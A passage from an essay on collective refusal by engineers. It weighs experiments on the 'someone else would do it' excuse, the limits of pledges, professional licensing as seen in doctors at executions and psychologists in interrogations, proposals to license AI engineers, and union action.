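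Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Both sides agree that the stated reasons concerned the handling of information. This matters for any pledge that covers several firms, because its organisers have to find out what people at rival companies would agree to. A confidentiality policy can make that conversation grounds for dismissal, whether or not it did so here.

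The researchers worried most about the effect on those who stayed. Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew what the company allowed. OpenAI employees had been willing to sign before, and made up 394 of the 1,171 signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that by the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company.

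Even a little fear can greatly reduce the chance that refusals stop a project. In the field of 20 specialists, if a few dismissals lowered each person's chance of refusing from 30 to 20 per cent, the chance of stopping the project would fall from 58 to 20 per cent.

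## How believing oneself replaceable changes what people do

Workers go along with projects they dislike partly because they fear dismissal and partly because they expect that someone else would do the work if they refused. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped the energy company Enron conceal huge losses. Fastow said that if he had ever refused, "they would have just found another CFO", though he didn't think this excused him. People who believe they are replaceable are more likely to take part, and if enough of them do, they make the belief true.

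### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues tested this on 252 people, mostly students, in Bonn. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or to earn nothing and let it live. They had watched a video of mice being gassed. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with each group responsible for eight mice. Every member who agreed to the killing earned €10, and a single agreement was enough to kill all eight mice. Members chose at the same time, without knowing what the others chose. The animals were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise all have died, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

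Among people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. Every group had at least one member who took it, so all the groups' mice died. If being in a group made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred.

Every mouse died mostly because saving one required all eight group members to refuse. If they had refused as often as people deciding alone, the chance of all eight refusing would still have been only 0.7 per cent.

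That calculation treats killing eight mice as no worse than killing one. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9 per cent of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. At that rate, nearly half of the groups would have spared their mice. But the estimate assumes that how much people care about mice is unrelated to how much they expect others to care. If people who care more also tend to expect more care from others, 8.9 per cent is too low, and the belief that someone else would kill the mice anyway explains fewer of the deaths.

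The researchers also asked group members how likely it was that all seven others had refused, in which case their own choice would decide the outcome. People who gave a higher figure were much less likely to take the money. But about 18 per cent of those who put the chance at zero also refused, as some people did in the gun experiment.

### How the expectation feeds on itself

Falk and colleagues use the same rule as before, that someone who cares only about the outcome refuses if q·V > c. Here c is €10, V is what saving the mice is worth to the participant, and q, the chance of being pivotal, depends on how many other people refuse. If each person refuses with probability r, the chance that all seven others do is

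q = r⁷

Someone who decides alone knows that refusing will save the mice, so they refuse if the mice's lives are worth more than €10 to them. In a group where 54 per cent refuse, one person's refusal has only a 1.3 per cent chance of saving the mice, so only people who value the mice's lives at more than about €750 still refuse. Some who would have refused alone now take the money, which lowers the share who refuse and gives the others less reason to do so. At 41.4 per cent, the share who actually refused in the groups, a person would have to value the mice's lives at more than about €4,800 to refuse. The decline stops when nearly all the remaining refusers are people who would refuse whatever the others did.

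Using the model and their estimates of how much people cared, Falk and colleagues calculated where behaviour would settle if everyone's expectations were correct. In groups of eight, practically everybody who weighed the consequences would take the money. Fewer participants actually did, because they greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. In groups of three, the share of people taking the money could settle at 14 per cent or at 86 per cent, even if their morals were the same, depending on what they expected of each other.

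In a second experiment, 481 new participants could each keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Some decided alone and others in groups of eight, where the charity received €120 if all eight members gave up their €10, and otherwise nothing. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent in the groups, and none of the 15 groups made its donation. The researchers then announced a surprise second round and told each group that its donation had been lost. In that round, the share keeping the money rose to about 71 per cent in the groups but barely changed among people deciding alone.

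In another 30 groups, members chose in turn and could see earlier choices. The first to choose kept the money 43.3 per cent of the time, about as often as people deciding alone. Once somebody had kept the money and the donation was lost, 145 of the 153 people who chose later also kept theirs. In the second round, 76.7 per cent of the first to choose kept the money. Only two of the 30 groups made their donation in either round.

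When an engineer joins a project already under way, others have agreed to do the work, and an engineer who refuses may lose a salary without stopping anything. Refusal is easier to sustain before anyone has started, so a pledge that people sign before a project exists has an advantage over a petition against one already running.

### Markets where anyone can step in

Few workplaces have a rule that one person's agreement settles everything. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) studied replacement in ordinary buying and selling. Five buyers and five sellers traded imaginary goods for real money, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades gave the buyer and seller as much as €3.80 to share, but this shrank to €0.20 by the last trades.

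The researchers ran three versions of the market, with 100 participants in each. In the first, each person could trade once, and in the second, each could trade up to three times. A seller who stayed out of either of these markets reduced the number of possible trades, whatever the others did. The third market had no personal limit, so the remaining traders could make every trade that someone gave up.

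| Limit on each trader | Most trades possible | Share of possible trades made | Traders who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One trade | 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades | 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 15 | 99% | 83% |

When the people in the unlimited market decided individually, outside the market, only 9 per cent were willing to cancel a donation for 20 cents.

Traders in the unlimited market seem to have broken a norm that they still recognised. One wrote afterwards, "Today, my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow". At the end of the experiment, Ziegler and colleagues asked participants to rate how appropriate it was to cancel a €1.50 donation for €1, and rewarded them for matching the most common answer in their session. The ratings therefore measure what people think the shared standard is, which may differ from their own opinion. Participants judged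 cancelling the donation slightly less harshly in a market than in an individual decision, but the average rating in every setting was "somewhat socially inappropriate" or worse, and it did not differ significantly between the three markets.

These figures have two possible explanations. With no limits, a few callous traders may have made most of the trades, much as the least reluctant people took the harmful jobs in the laboratory labour markets. Or people who did care about the vaccines may have traded because they expected someone else to do it if they didn't.

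Before trading began, Ziegler and colleagues measured how much money each person wanted for cancelling a donation. In the unlimited market, 94 per cent of those who cared less than the median tried to make the 20-cent trades, but so did 72 per cent of those who cared more. The researchers then formed markets entirely from people near the middle of the range and told them so. These groups had hardly any callous traders but still made 99.8 per cent of the possible trades, while groups drawn from the two extremes made all of them.

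A further experiment changed what people expected. Before a late, low-profit trade, some participants saw figures from an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had tried to make it, and others saw figures from a session in which nobody had. Those who saw the lower figure expected about 3.7 fewer people to be active. Among the traders who moved first, 44 per cent of those who saw the lower figure tried to trade, compared with 70 per cent of those who saw the higher one. Since the researchers decided who saw which figure, this is good evidence that expectations change behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

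The result is weaker evidence about why people trade more when they expect others to trade. Someone who hears that everyone is trading may conclude that abstaining is pointless, or that trading is normal. In the market limited to three trades each, abstaining did reduce the possible total, but people who expected others to be active were still more likely to trade. Some of the effect may therefore be imitation.

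The researchers also had trouble measuring beliefs. They asked participants how many others would trade, with a bonus for a correct answer, and separately how likely it was that the trade depended on their own decision. The two answers should have been closely related but were uncorrelated, and only the first was linked to trading. The comparison between the limited and unlimited markets doesn't depend on either answer.

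### Whether a norm can stop the excuse

In the unlimited market, a norm that people recognised did almost nothing to restrain them. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion from a series of experiments on whether people use the replacement excuse to justify selfish acts. An earlier version (2017) stated firmly that people did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the act as immoral. Where no norm existed, they were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

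The published article more cautiously describes the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. This wording seems better because an experiment can fail to detect a small effect.

*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025), a preliminary draft, is partly an attempt to explain why the two sets of results differ. Danzer and Holzmann asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions in three cases: a flight or a train from Munich to Paris, apples from New Zealand or Germany, and an ordinary or an organic cotton T-shirt. Some participants also read a sentence offering the replacement excuse. For the flight, they read that the plane would take off anyway and someone else might take the seat.

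The sentence raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points, from roughly a third. It raised the share choosing the ordinary T-shirt by 5.4 points, though with less statistical certainty, and had no clear effect on the choice of apples. A different excuse, that the seat might stay empty or the goods go to waste, had larger effects on all three choices.

For a random fifth of participants, the researchers put one choice into effect. Participants who had picked the cheaper product received the difference in price. For the others, a climate charity received a donation to cut emissions. Nobody could replace a participant in that decision, so the excuse of being replaceable did not apply to the real consequences. The excuse still affected participants' choices, which suggests that a manager who tells staff they are replaceable can make them more willing to take part even when they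 aren't replaceable.

Danzer and Holzmann also found that the replacement excuse changed how people perceived the norm. Those who read it expected more people to choose the flight, and they rated the ordinary T-shirt and the New Zealand apples as more socially acceptable than the control group did. However, they were no more likely to choose the apples, and they chose the flight more often even though its acceptability rating did not clearly rise. Some of the change in the ratings also appeared among people who had read only neutral facts about the products, so the excuse can't be the only cause.

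Norms may therefore restrain people in some experiments and not others partly because the norms differ in strength. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, 841 of 1,022 participants said taking €1 instead of donating €1.50 was inappropriate, but the average judgement was mild. Falk and colleagues did not measure the norm about killing mice, and nearly half of the people deciding alone were willing to kill a mouse for €10.

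People also respond to what they see others do. The traders in the unlimited market saw repeated trades go through, so they knew that others were ignoring the norm. *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a conference paper on consumers, classifies Bartling and Özdemir's work as a study outside markets. It interprets the earlier results as depending both on norms and on people's beliefs about whether their own choice changes the outcome. A norm may hold people back only while they expect others to follow it. This would fit both sets of results, but testing it would require an experiment that varied the norm and the expectation separately.

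Some evidence also suggests that expectations matter less than these experiments indicate. In a later study of consumption, Holzmann (2026) let one consumer replace another who held back. Total harm rose, but apparently because people took up what others had given up, not because those who expected to be replaced behaved differently. Making replacement possible also reduced support for a price on carbon dioxide by five percentage points, though only when the revenue went into the general state budget.

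### From the laboratory to a job

All of these participants risked small sums, usually among strangers, in sessions that lasted a couple of hours at most. An engineer has a career and a salary at stake, so refusing costs far more than €10, but a deportation database also does more harm than a cancelled vaccine. In the model, the decision depends on the size of the harm relative to the cost of refusing, and that ratio could be higher or lower at work than in the laboratory.

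Being visible to colleagues can also make workers either more or less likely to keep a pledge. In the mouse experiment, participants collected their pay in sealed envelopes so nobody could tell what they had chosen. In a workplace, colleagues usually know who is working on what, and they may remember for years who broke a promise. If they disapprove of a project, the norm against it has more force than it had in the experiment, but if the whole team treats the project as normal, refusing to work on it damages a worker's reputation.

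The evidence on repeated choices is less encouraging for pledges. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) gave people in Zurich a choice between money for themselves and an operation for a leprosy patient in India. They varied whether participants bargained in a market or decided individually, and whether they did so once or ten times. They found that repetition eroded moral behaviour but the market itself did not. Ziegler and colleagues found evidence that both did. Among people deciding individually, 49 per cent cancelled a donation for no more than its value in the first round, and 59 per cent did so at least once in four rounds. In the market with one trade each, the figures were 62 and 89 per cent. Part of the rise comes from having four chances to cancel instead of one.

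An employee also has many chances to give in, because a manager can ask again next month. Someone who has refused three times while the project carried on has learned, like the groups whose donation disappeared, that refusing did not change the outcome. However, an engineer can avoid further requests by moving to another team or company, which no laboratory participant could do.

The experiments differ from engineering jobs most in how replacement works. In the mouse groups, one willing person was enough, and in Ziegler and colleagues' unlimited market, any one trader could make all the trades. A human engineer can fill only one post, so each refusal leaves fewer spare workers to replace the next person who refuses. The excuse that someone else would do the work should therefore be most tempting in ordinary programming, where spare workers are plentiful and an AI system can take on almost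 any task, and least tempting among specialists who know they are scarce.

The effect probably runs in the same direction in employment, since it appeared with mice, donations and plane tickets, but we can't infer its size there from these studies. It was about 13 percentage points in the mouse groups, about 5 among the German consumers, and 50 or more among the traders in the unlimited market, so the details of the setting strongly affect its size even inside the laboratory.

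### What non-signers learn from a pledge

A pledge may matter more for the norm it creates than for the work its signers refuse, because that norm can also influence the people who would replace the signers.

Suppose a pledge changed the norm enough to raise everyone's chance of refusing from 30 to 40 per cent, even among people who never signed. In the earlier example with 20 specialists, the chance of stopping the project would rise from 58 to 87 per cent. With 40 specialists, it would rise from one in 200,000 to about one in 800. A modest increase in people's willingness to refuse can therefore stop a project when replacements are scarce, but it has little effect when there is a large surplus of workers.

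Stating the norm is unlikely to be enough to change behavior. The traders in the unlimited market knew that their trades were improper, and the software developers who read the ACM code of ethics answered much like those who hadn't. But telling people that others had held back did affect how they acted. On this evidence, a pledge has the most influence when it gives a worker good reason to expect that the colleagues who could take the job will refuse it too.

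A long list of signatures may not persuade workers that others would also refuse. The Never Again signers were a small part of the American technology workforce, and anyone looking for an excuse could point to all the people who had not signed. The share of a particular team or specialty that has signed is more informative, provided it is high. Workers may also underestimate how much their peers care. After trading in the unlimited market, participants in Ziegler and colleagues' study thought their peers cared less about the donations than they really did, and the students in the job-search survey may have made the same mistake about their field.

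The campaign against Star Wars came closest to providing this kind of information, because its organisers could tell physicists in many university departments that most of their colleagues had promised to refuse the programme's money. The letter from staff at industrial and government laboratories contained no such promise, so staff there could not learn the same about their colleagues.

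## Why licensing binds the replacement as well

*Licensing* is a legal rule that only people approved by an authority may do certain work, and the authority can withdraw its approval. If a surgeon refuses a hospital's order to operate without the patient's consent, the hospital can't solve its problem by finding a more willing surgeon, because any qualified replacement holds the same licence and could lose it for the same operation. Unlike a pledge, which binds only the people who sign it, a licence also binds colleagues who promised nothing and may not share the first surgeon's objection.

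### How the duty reaches the next person asked

The law reserves the work for licence holders, so an employer can't give it to anyone without a licence. A state board or professional body sets rules for all licence holders, including any replacement. If a holder breaks a rule, a client or colleague can complain, and the board can suspend or revoke the licence after a hearing. A doctor who loses their licence can't practise at any hospital, while a dismissed engineer can still apply to their former employer's competitors.

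This changes the decision even for somebody who has no moral objection to the work. Such a person will turn down a forbidden job if

h·K > g

where g is the extra pay for taking it, h is the chance that taking it costs the licence, and K is what the licence is worth in future earnings. Suppose the job pays $50,000 more than the alternative and the licence is worth $2 million. Then a 3 per cent chance of losing the licence is enough to make the job a bad bargain. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), an essay in favour of licensing AI engineers, Sharma writes that "when your license is on the line, you don't cut it close". But if the board never punishes this kind of work, h is zero and the licence deters nobody.

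A rule that most people obey can stop a project that needs many workers. In the earlier example of 40 specialists and 15 posts, each specialist had a 30 per cent chance of refusing, and the project stopped about once in 200,000 times. If a licensing rule raises that chance to 80 per cent, the project stops more than 99 per cent of the time. The rule is weaker when a job needs only one willing person. If fifty engineers could do the job and each has a 99 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that at least one of them will do it is still 40 per cent.

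A lawyer who replaces one who withdrew from a case can still lose his licence, as happened after the 2020 American presidential election. That November two law firms, Snell & Wilmer and Porter Wright, withdrew from cases over the results in Arizona and Pennsylvania. Within days Rudy Giuliani, a former mayor of New York, was arguing the Pennsylvania case. New York suspended his law licence in June 2021 and disbarred him in July 2024 for false statements about the election. A programmer who replaced a refuser would have risked little more than bad publicity. Giuliani's punishment came too late to affect the lawsuit, which a judge had dismissed in November 2020. He was also punished under the rule against dishonesty, which would not apply to a lawyer who argued honestly for a client other lawyers found repugnant.

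Sharma also expects a licence to protect the person who refuses, because an employer gains little by dismissing someone whose replacement must also refuse. But a licence can impose a duty to act without giving the worker a right to keep the job. In 1985 Roger Balla, the in-house lawyer of an Illinois company called Gambro, told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of substandard kidney dialysis equipment. Gambro dismissed him, he reported the shipment, and federal officials seized it. Balla sued over his dismissal, but the state's highest court ruled against him in 1991, partly because his profession's rules had obliged him to report the danger anyway.

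### What an oath leaves out

Müller and colleagues examined whether an oath could partly substitute for a licence in a field that has none. They considered what each line of Louis Lasagna's 1964 version of the Hippocratic Oath, which about a third of American medical schools use, would mean for a mathematician. The first line is already hard to adapt. In it, a new doctor enters a covenant, which they read as an agreement with the doctor's peers and the national body that accredits doctors. Most mathematical societies don't accredit anyone, and mathematics graduates go on to work as software engineers, analysts or statisticians, so it isn't clear who would swear the oath or to whom.

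The medical oath also contains little detail about how a doctor should act, since it only reminds doctors of the training and regulation behind it. If a medical school dropped the ceremony, its graduates would still need a licence to practise and could still lose it. A field that adopts only the ceremony gets something like operations research's Oath of Prometheus, which few people signed and nobody could enforce.

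A written code has the same weakness if membership in the body that issues it is voluntary. Chiodo suggests that mathematical societies could at least investigate complaints of unethical work and publish what they find. He accepts the findings would have no legal force, but thinks publicity might still deter people. It might deter someone who values the society's good opinion, but an employer could look for a replacement who doesn't.

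### Who needs a licence, and who can take it away

Professions differ in how much work they reserve and whom they let off. The table describes the United States, where states issue most licences.

| Occupation | Who may practise | Who can remove them | Are employees of private firms exempt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Only licensed doctors may practise medicine | State medical board | No |
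| Law | Only licensed lawyers may represent clients or give legal advice | State courts, usually through a disciplinary body | No, in-house lawyers also need a licence |
| Actuarial work | Anyone may do the calculations, but some pension and insurance reports need a qualified actuary's signature | The profession's own bodies, and a federal board for pension actuaries | No |
| Engineering | Licensed engineers must take responsibility for work offered to the public, such as plans for a bridge | State engineering board | In most states, yes, if they work on their employer's own products |
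| Software | Anyone | Nobody | There is no licence to be exempt from |

Actuaries, who calculate the risks and costs of insurance and pensions, show that a profession can regulate mathematical work done inside companies. Chiodo describes them as having "all the apparatus of a profession such as medicine", including compulsory training throughout their careers. In Britain a single body represents and regulates them, and its code forbids members from acting when they have an unresolved conflict of interest. An insurer that wants a more flattering report can look for a different actuary, but that actuary has to follow the same code.

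Statisticians have a professional code but don't need a license to practice. The Royal Statistical Society accredits British statisticians, and its code puts the public good above any obligation to an employer. But an employer can hire a statistician who never joined. The society can withdraw its accreditation from someone who breaks the code, but it can't stop that person from working as a statistician.

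### Why most software work falls outside

States could in principle have applied their engineering licensing laws to software developers. But most American states have an *industrial exemption*, which lets a company's employees design its own products without a licence. It is usually justified on the grounds that the manufacturer is responsible for the product. An engineer who designs a bridge for a city needs a licence, while one who designs a guidance system for a missile manufacturer usually doesn't. So even if every state treated programming as engineering, most staff at Google or Palantir still wouldn't need a licence.

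Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The following year the ACM, a computing society, opposed licensing them because it considered the idea premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. The national council that sets American engineering exams introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, but dropped it after April 2019 because only 81 candidates had taken it in six years. Hardly any employers required the licence, so few developers had a reason to take the exam.

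Canadian engineering regulators protect the word "engineer" more strictly. Technology companies in Alberta objected to limits on the job title "software engineer", and in 2023 the province changed the law to let people use it without a licence.

Sharma cites rulings in which American judges refused to recognise "computer malpractice" because programmers have no licensing law or binding code. A federal court in New Jersey reasoned in 1992 that clients trust professionals more than ordinary sellers because licensing and professional rules hold professionals to a higher standard. Without licensing, courts have no professional standard to apply, so an engineer who refuses shoddy or dangerous work can't point to rulings that would also bind a replacement.

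### Doctors and executions

Lethal injection is a hard test of licensing because the medical profession opposes the work and the state is the customer. Most American executions since the early 1980s have used this method, in which prison staff inject drugs into a vein, often with medical help.

The rule against taking part in executions is far more specific than the Hippocratic Oath. Under *Capital punishment*, in the American Medical Association's code of ethics, a doctor may hold any opinion of the death penalty but "must not participate in a legally authorized execution". Forbidden acts include starting an intravenous line, monitoring the prisoner's heartbeat, even remotely, and giving technical advice. A doctor may certify the death after someone else has declared it, or relieve the prisoner's suffering before the execution if the prisoner asks.

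The association has held this position since 1980, but it can only expel members. Around 2009, about a fifth of American doctors belonged to it, and an expelled member could go on practising because only state medical boards can take away a licence. Alper (2009), in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*, searched the laws and regulations of all 50 states and found that only seven states with the death penalty mentioned the association's ethics in their rules for doctors. One of the seven, Maryland, added that its board didn't have to follow those ethics. Doctors had taken part in hundreds of lethal injections by then, and no board had ever disciplined one for it.

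North Carolina's medical board already had legal authority to discipline doctors for breaching the profession's ethics, and in 2007 it warned that it could use this authority against doctors who helped with executions. It objected only to active help, such as monitoring vital signs, and not to a doctor's presence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Boards Ban on Doctor Participation*. The prison department sued, and in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled in its favor. The court reasoned that the legislature had both created the board and required a doctor at executions, so the board could not punish doctors for doing what the law envisaged. The dissenting judges thought the board had acted within the powers the legislature gave it. The decision struck down the only policy of its kind in the country, American Medical News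 (2009) reported.

Courts in California and Georgia had already rejected attempts to make medical boards act against doctors who take part in executions. In Georgia the trial judge asked how many of the state's doctors belonged to the association. Legislatures in other states acted without waiting for a lawsuit. Human Rights Watch found in 1994 that eleven of the 25 states then using lethal injection had declared that it was not a medical procedure, and seven let pharmacists supply the drugs without a prescription. That year opponents of the death penalty asked the Illinois board to discipline any doctor who helped execute the serial killer John Wayne Gacy. Illinois responded by passing one of the first laws to shield such doctors from their board. Many states also keep the names of execution staff secret, so people who want to file a complaint don't know whom to report.

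States therefore used doctors who were willing to break the profession's rule, and staff it did not cover. In Maryland, Alper reports, paramedics and nursing assistants carried out the executions while a doctor watched the heart monitor. In one Georgia execution, nurses couldn't find a usable vein, so a doctor put a line into a larger one. Prisons need very few such people. About 850,000 doctors held an American licence in 2010, so even if 99.9 per cent had refused, 850 would have been left. The real share was probably much lower. In a survey of American doctors that Neil Farber and colleagues published in 2001, 41 per cent of those who replied were willing to do at least one thing the association forbids, and only 3 per cent knew of any guidelines on the subject.

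Refusal worked for a while where a court required scarce skills. In February 2006 a federal judge told California to have an anaesthesiologist attend the execution of Michael Morales or to change its method. Two anaesthesiologists agreed but withdrew hours beforehand, when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke up. The state then failed to find a licensed professional who would inject a single fatal drug, and called off the execution. California has not executed anyone since, though more because of later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium than because of the two withdrawals. Missouri approached nearly 300 anaesthesiologists after a similar order and found none willing. But an appeals court lifted the requirement in 2007, and by 2008 the state had recruited an anaesthesiologist for its execution team.

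The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that certifies specialists, can penalise doctors without relying on the state. In February 2010 it decided that members who take part in executions would lose their certification, according to Amnesty International USA's *Medical Ethics and Executions* (2010). KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections* noted that most hospitals will not employ an anaesthesiologist without certification, so losing it can end a career even if the doctor keeps their licence. In an article summarised in The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011), two ethicists objected that this went too far and that private groups should at most censure or expel such doctors. The rule covers only one specialty, however, and states could turn to other doctors or do without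 doctors altogether.

States could also change the job. In 2015 North Carolina let nurses and paramedics do the monitoring that its law had previously assigned to a doctor. Alabama failed to execute Kenneth Smith in November 2022 because staff couldn't place an intravenous line, and in January 2024 it executed him with nitrogen gas, which needs no line. The United States carried out 46 executions in 2010, the year of the anaesthesiologists' rule, and more than 40 in 2025. The annual number fell by more than half in between, but during those years states also had trouble buying the drugs, and public support for the death penalty declined.

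Some doctors take part in executions because of who would replace them. In Alper's article, the anaesthesiologist David Waisel argues that banning doctors makes a botched execution more likely, since less skilled people will do the work. This is an unusually strong form of the replacement excuse, because the prisoner suffers from the replacement's mistakes. Alper finds it persuasive enough to doubt that boards should intervene even where they could. But a doctor's limited role may grow. One doctor agreed only to watch a heart monitor, but was soon inserting the lines and helping whenever something went wrong.

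### Psychologists and military interrogation

The medical association kept its rule, but the states overrode it. The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for American psychologists, instead made its rules fit what the military wanted.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States interrogated suspected terrorists at Guantánamo Bay and in secret CIA prisons. Two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, designed the CIA's programme, which included waterboarding, and their company received $81 million. Other psychologists advised military interrogators. In 2002 the American Psychological Association (APA) revised its ethics code to let members follow the law or a government order if they could not resolve its conflict with the code. In 2005 an APA task force concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on interrogations if they took no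 part in torture. Most of its voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

Psychiatrists are medical doctors, and their association is separate from the psychologists'. In May 2006 it told its members not to take part directly in interrogations. A few weeks later the Pentagon said it would try to use only psychologists as advisers, replacing psychiatrists with members of a related profession that had a looser rule.

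Members of the American Psychological Association (APA) voted in 2008 to bar psychologists from working at sites that violated international law, except on behalf of the detainees, but its leaders did not make the ban enforceable. In 2015 an investigation by David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, concluded that APA officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the association's rules no stricter than the military's. He found that one motive was to please the department, a large employer of psychologists. Several of the people Hoffman criticised dispute his findings, and some sued.

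That August the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of the year the military had sharply cut back psychologists' work with detainees at Guantánamo. A clear rule for a whole profession therefore changed what a powerful customer did, but most of the interrogations had ended long before the vote.

State licensing boards could have acted earlier, because a psychologist's licence doesn't depend on belonging to the APA. But many boards base their rules on the APA's code, so a change in the code also weakened the rules for psychologists who had never joined. The Texas board dismissed a complaint against Mitchell. New York officials refused to investigate an army psychologist, John Leso, because they did not consider his work at Guantánamo the practice of psychology. Legislatures had used similar reasoning to declare that lethal injection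 was not a medical procedure.

### Proposals to license AI engineers

Sharma has set out the most detailed plan for licensing AI engineers under a system like medicine's. Congress would create a federal licensing board, so that engineers couldn't avoid a strict state by moving to a lax one. The federal government already licenses pilots and nuclear reactor operators. Anyone building commercial AI products would need a licence, while academic researchers and people who contribute to free, open-source software would not. The board would decide what counts as building AI, for instance whether someone who only assembles training data needs a licence.

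The board would also write technical and ethical standards and hear complaints, with penalties ranging from extra training to loss of the licence. People harmed by a product could sue its engineers for malpractice, and the engineers could defend themselves by showing they had followed the profession's standards. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give employers their own reason to avoid risky projects.

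In Britain, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman made a similar proposal in the Law Gazette in late 2023. They would regulate anyone who develops AI systems "in the course of business", whatever their degree or job title, much as Britain regulates people in finance by what they do. This deals with one problem Müller and colleagues found in mathematics, where job titles don't show who belongs to the profession.

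Sharma's proposal came up at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024, according to Fordham University's *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. But American AI laws such as California's SB 53 have imposed duties on companies rather than individual engineers.

Sharma argues in part that professionals can refuse to build something on moral grounds. Engineers might, for example, refuse to supply the FBI with face recognition until most agents using it had completed the training. Sharma says the government can't be relied on to curb abuses it sanctions, and offers the medical profession's stand against executions as a model. Alper's findings make that a poor example, since the stand had almost no force against the state. A federal board for AI engineers would face the same difficulty if it banned work on deportation databases, because Congress could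 exempt that work from the ban and the courts might rule that it already had.

### Objections to licensing engineers

Critics say that AI has no settled standard of practice for a board to enforce. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, who has considered treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, doubts that the idea suits AI engineers, because their field is so young. Sharma replies that medicine was in a worse state when it began to professionalise. In the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students couldn't write, and surgeons probed wounds with unwashed hands. Doctors campaigned for licensing laws as one way to raise standards, and a board for AI could likewise begin by banning the worst practices.

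Licensing is a good answer for technical standards, but the pledges are mostly about what a system is for. Engineers can agree on how to test a targeting system without agreeing on whether anyone should build it. As Müller and colleagues point out, honest and competent work on a harmful project has no ethical merit. They add that a doctor has an identifiable patient, whereas mathematical work affects employers, users and strangers whose interests conflict. Many weapons engineers believe they are protecting soldiers and civilians. A licensing board could ban their work only if most of the profession or the legislature opposed it, and the licence would then enforce a consensus that the pledge had failed to create.

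Work can also move abroad. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), sees the appeal of Sharma's idea but has never thought it feasible. Readers of his blog pointed out that anyone can download a model built in another country. A law could address this by covering every product sold in the United States, wherever its engineers live, as drug regulation does. Some of the work that pledges concern is also harder to move abroad. Classified military projects generally require security clearances, which foreigners can rarely get, so a domestic licence would cover nearly everyone eligible to work on them.

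Licensing keeps people out of jobs, sometimes for no good reason. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma concedes that some of these rules are indefensible but argues that they are no reason to abandon licensing where customers can't judge the quality of the work. Licensing also makes workers who refuse harder to replace, whatever they are refusing. In February 2024 most of South Korea's trainee doctors walked out over a plan to add 2,000 places a year to the country's medical schools. The government threatened their licences and sent military doctors to fill gaps, but hospitals still had to postpone operations. In 2025 the government returned the 2026 intake to the old level. The doctors had used the difficulty of replacing them to keep their numbers down,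 and AI engineers with the same power might do likewise.

The industry might also capture the board. Practising members often control licensing boards and can use them against competitors, as North Carolina's dental board did when it told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it. Sharma would limit the industry's influence by giving practising engineers no more than half the seats, funding the board properly, and perhaps leaving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. These safeguards might protect the board from AI companies, but they would help less when the government wants the work done, because the government would appoint the outside members and set the budget. The psychologists' association changed its rules to suit the Pentagon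 even though the government had less control over it than it would have over a licensing board.

A rule about who may write code does little if AI systems write most of it, a problem medicine did not face when it set up its licences. The law could instead require a licensed person to approve the finished product. Engineers already work this way. Unlicensed staff and software can prepare the drawings for a bridge, but a licensed engineer has to supervise the work and seal the plans.

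But an employer might then need only one willing licence holder. A government agency could also have an AI system build a database for its own use, which would not be a commercial product under Sharma's plan. To prevent that, Congress would have to forbid agencies from using software that no licensed engineer had approved.

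## How unions make refusal collective

Engineers can form a union without waiting for a legislature to set up a licensing board. Union members can then agree to stop work on the same day, so an employer who could have replaced two engineers who refused within a month may have to replace hundreds at once.

### What workers gain by refusing together

In the earlier example of 40 specialists and 15 posts, the project stops only if at least 26 specialists refuse. Suppose each has a 60 per cent chance of being willing to refuse. If they act separately, the project stops about 32 per cent of the time. If they hold a vote and everyone follows the result, it stops about 87 per cent of the time, because 21 supporters are enough to win the vote and the other 19 then refuse too.

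Union members can also share the cost of refusing. If six engineers each lose $100,000 by refusing, a union with 2,000 members could repay them in full for $300 a member, though strike funds usually cover only part of lost wages. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company, charges 1 per cent of pay. An engineer might pay $3,000 a year and a contractor $400 or less, and the money can support hourly workers during a strike, according to the union's *Frequently asked questions*.

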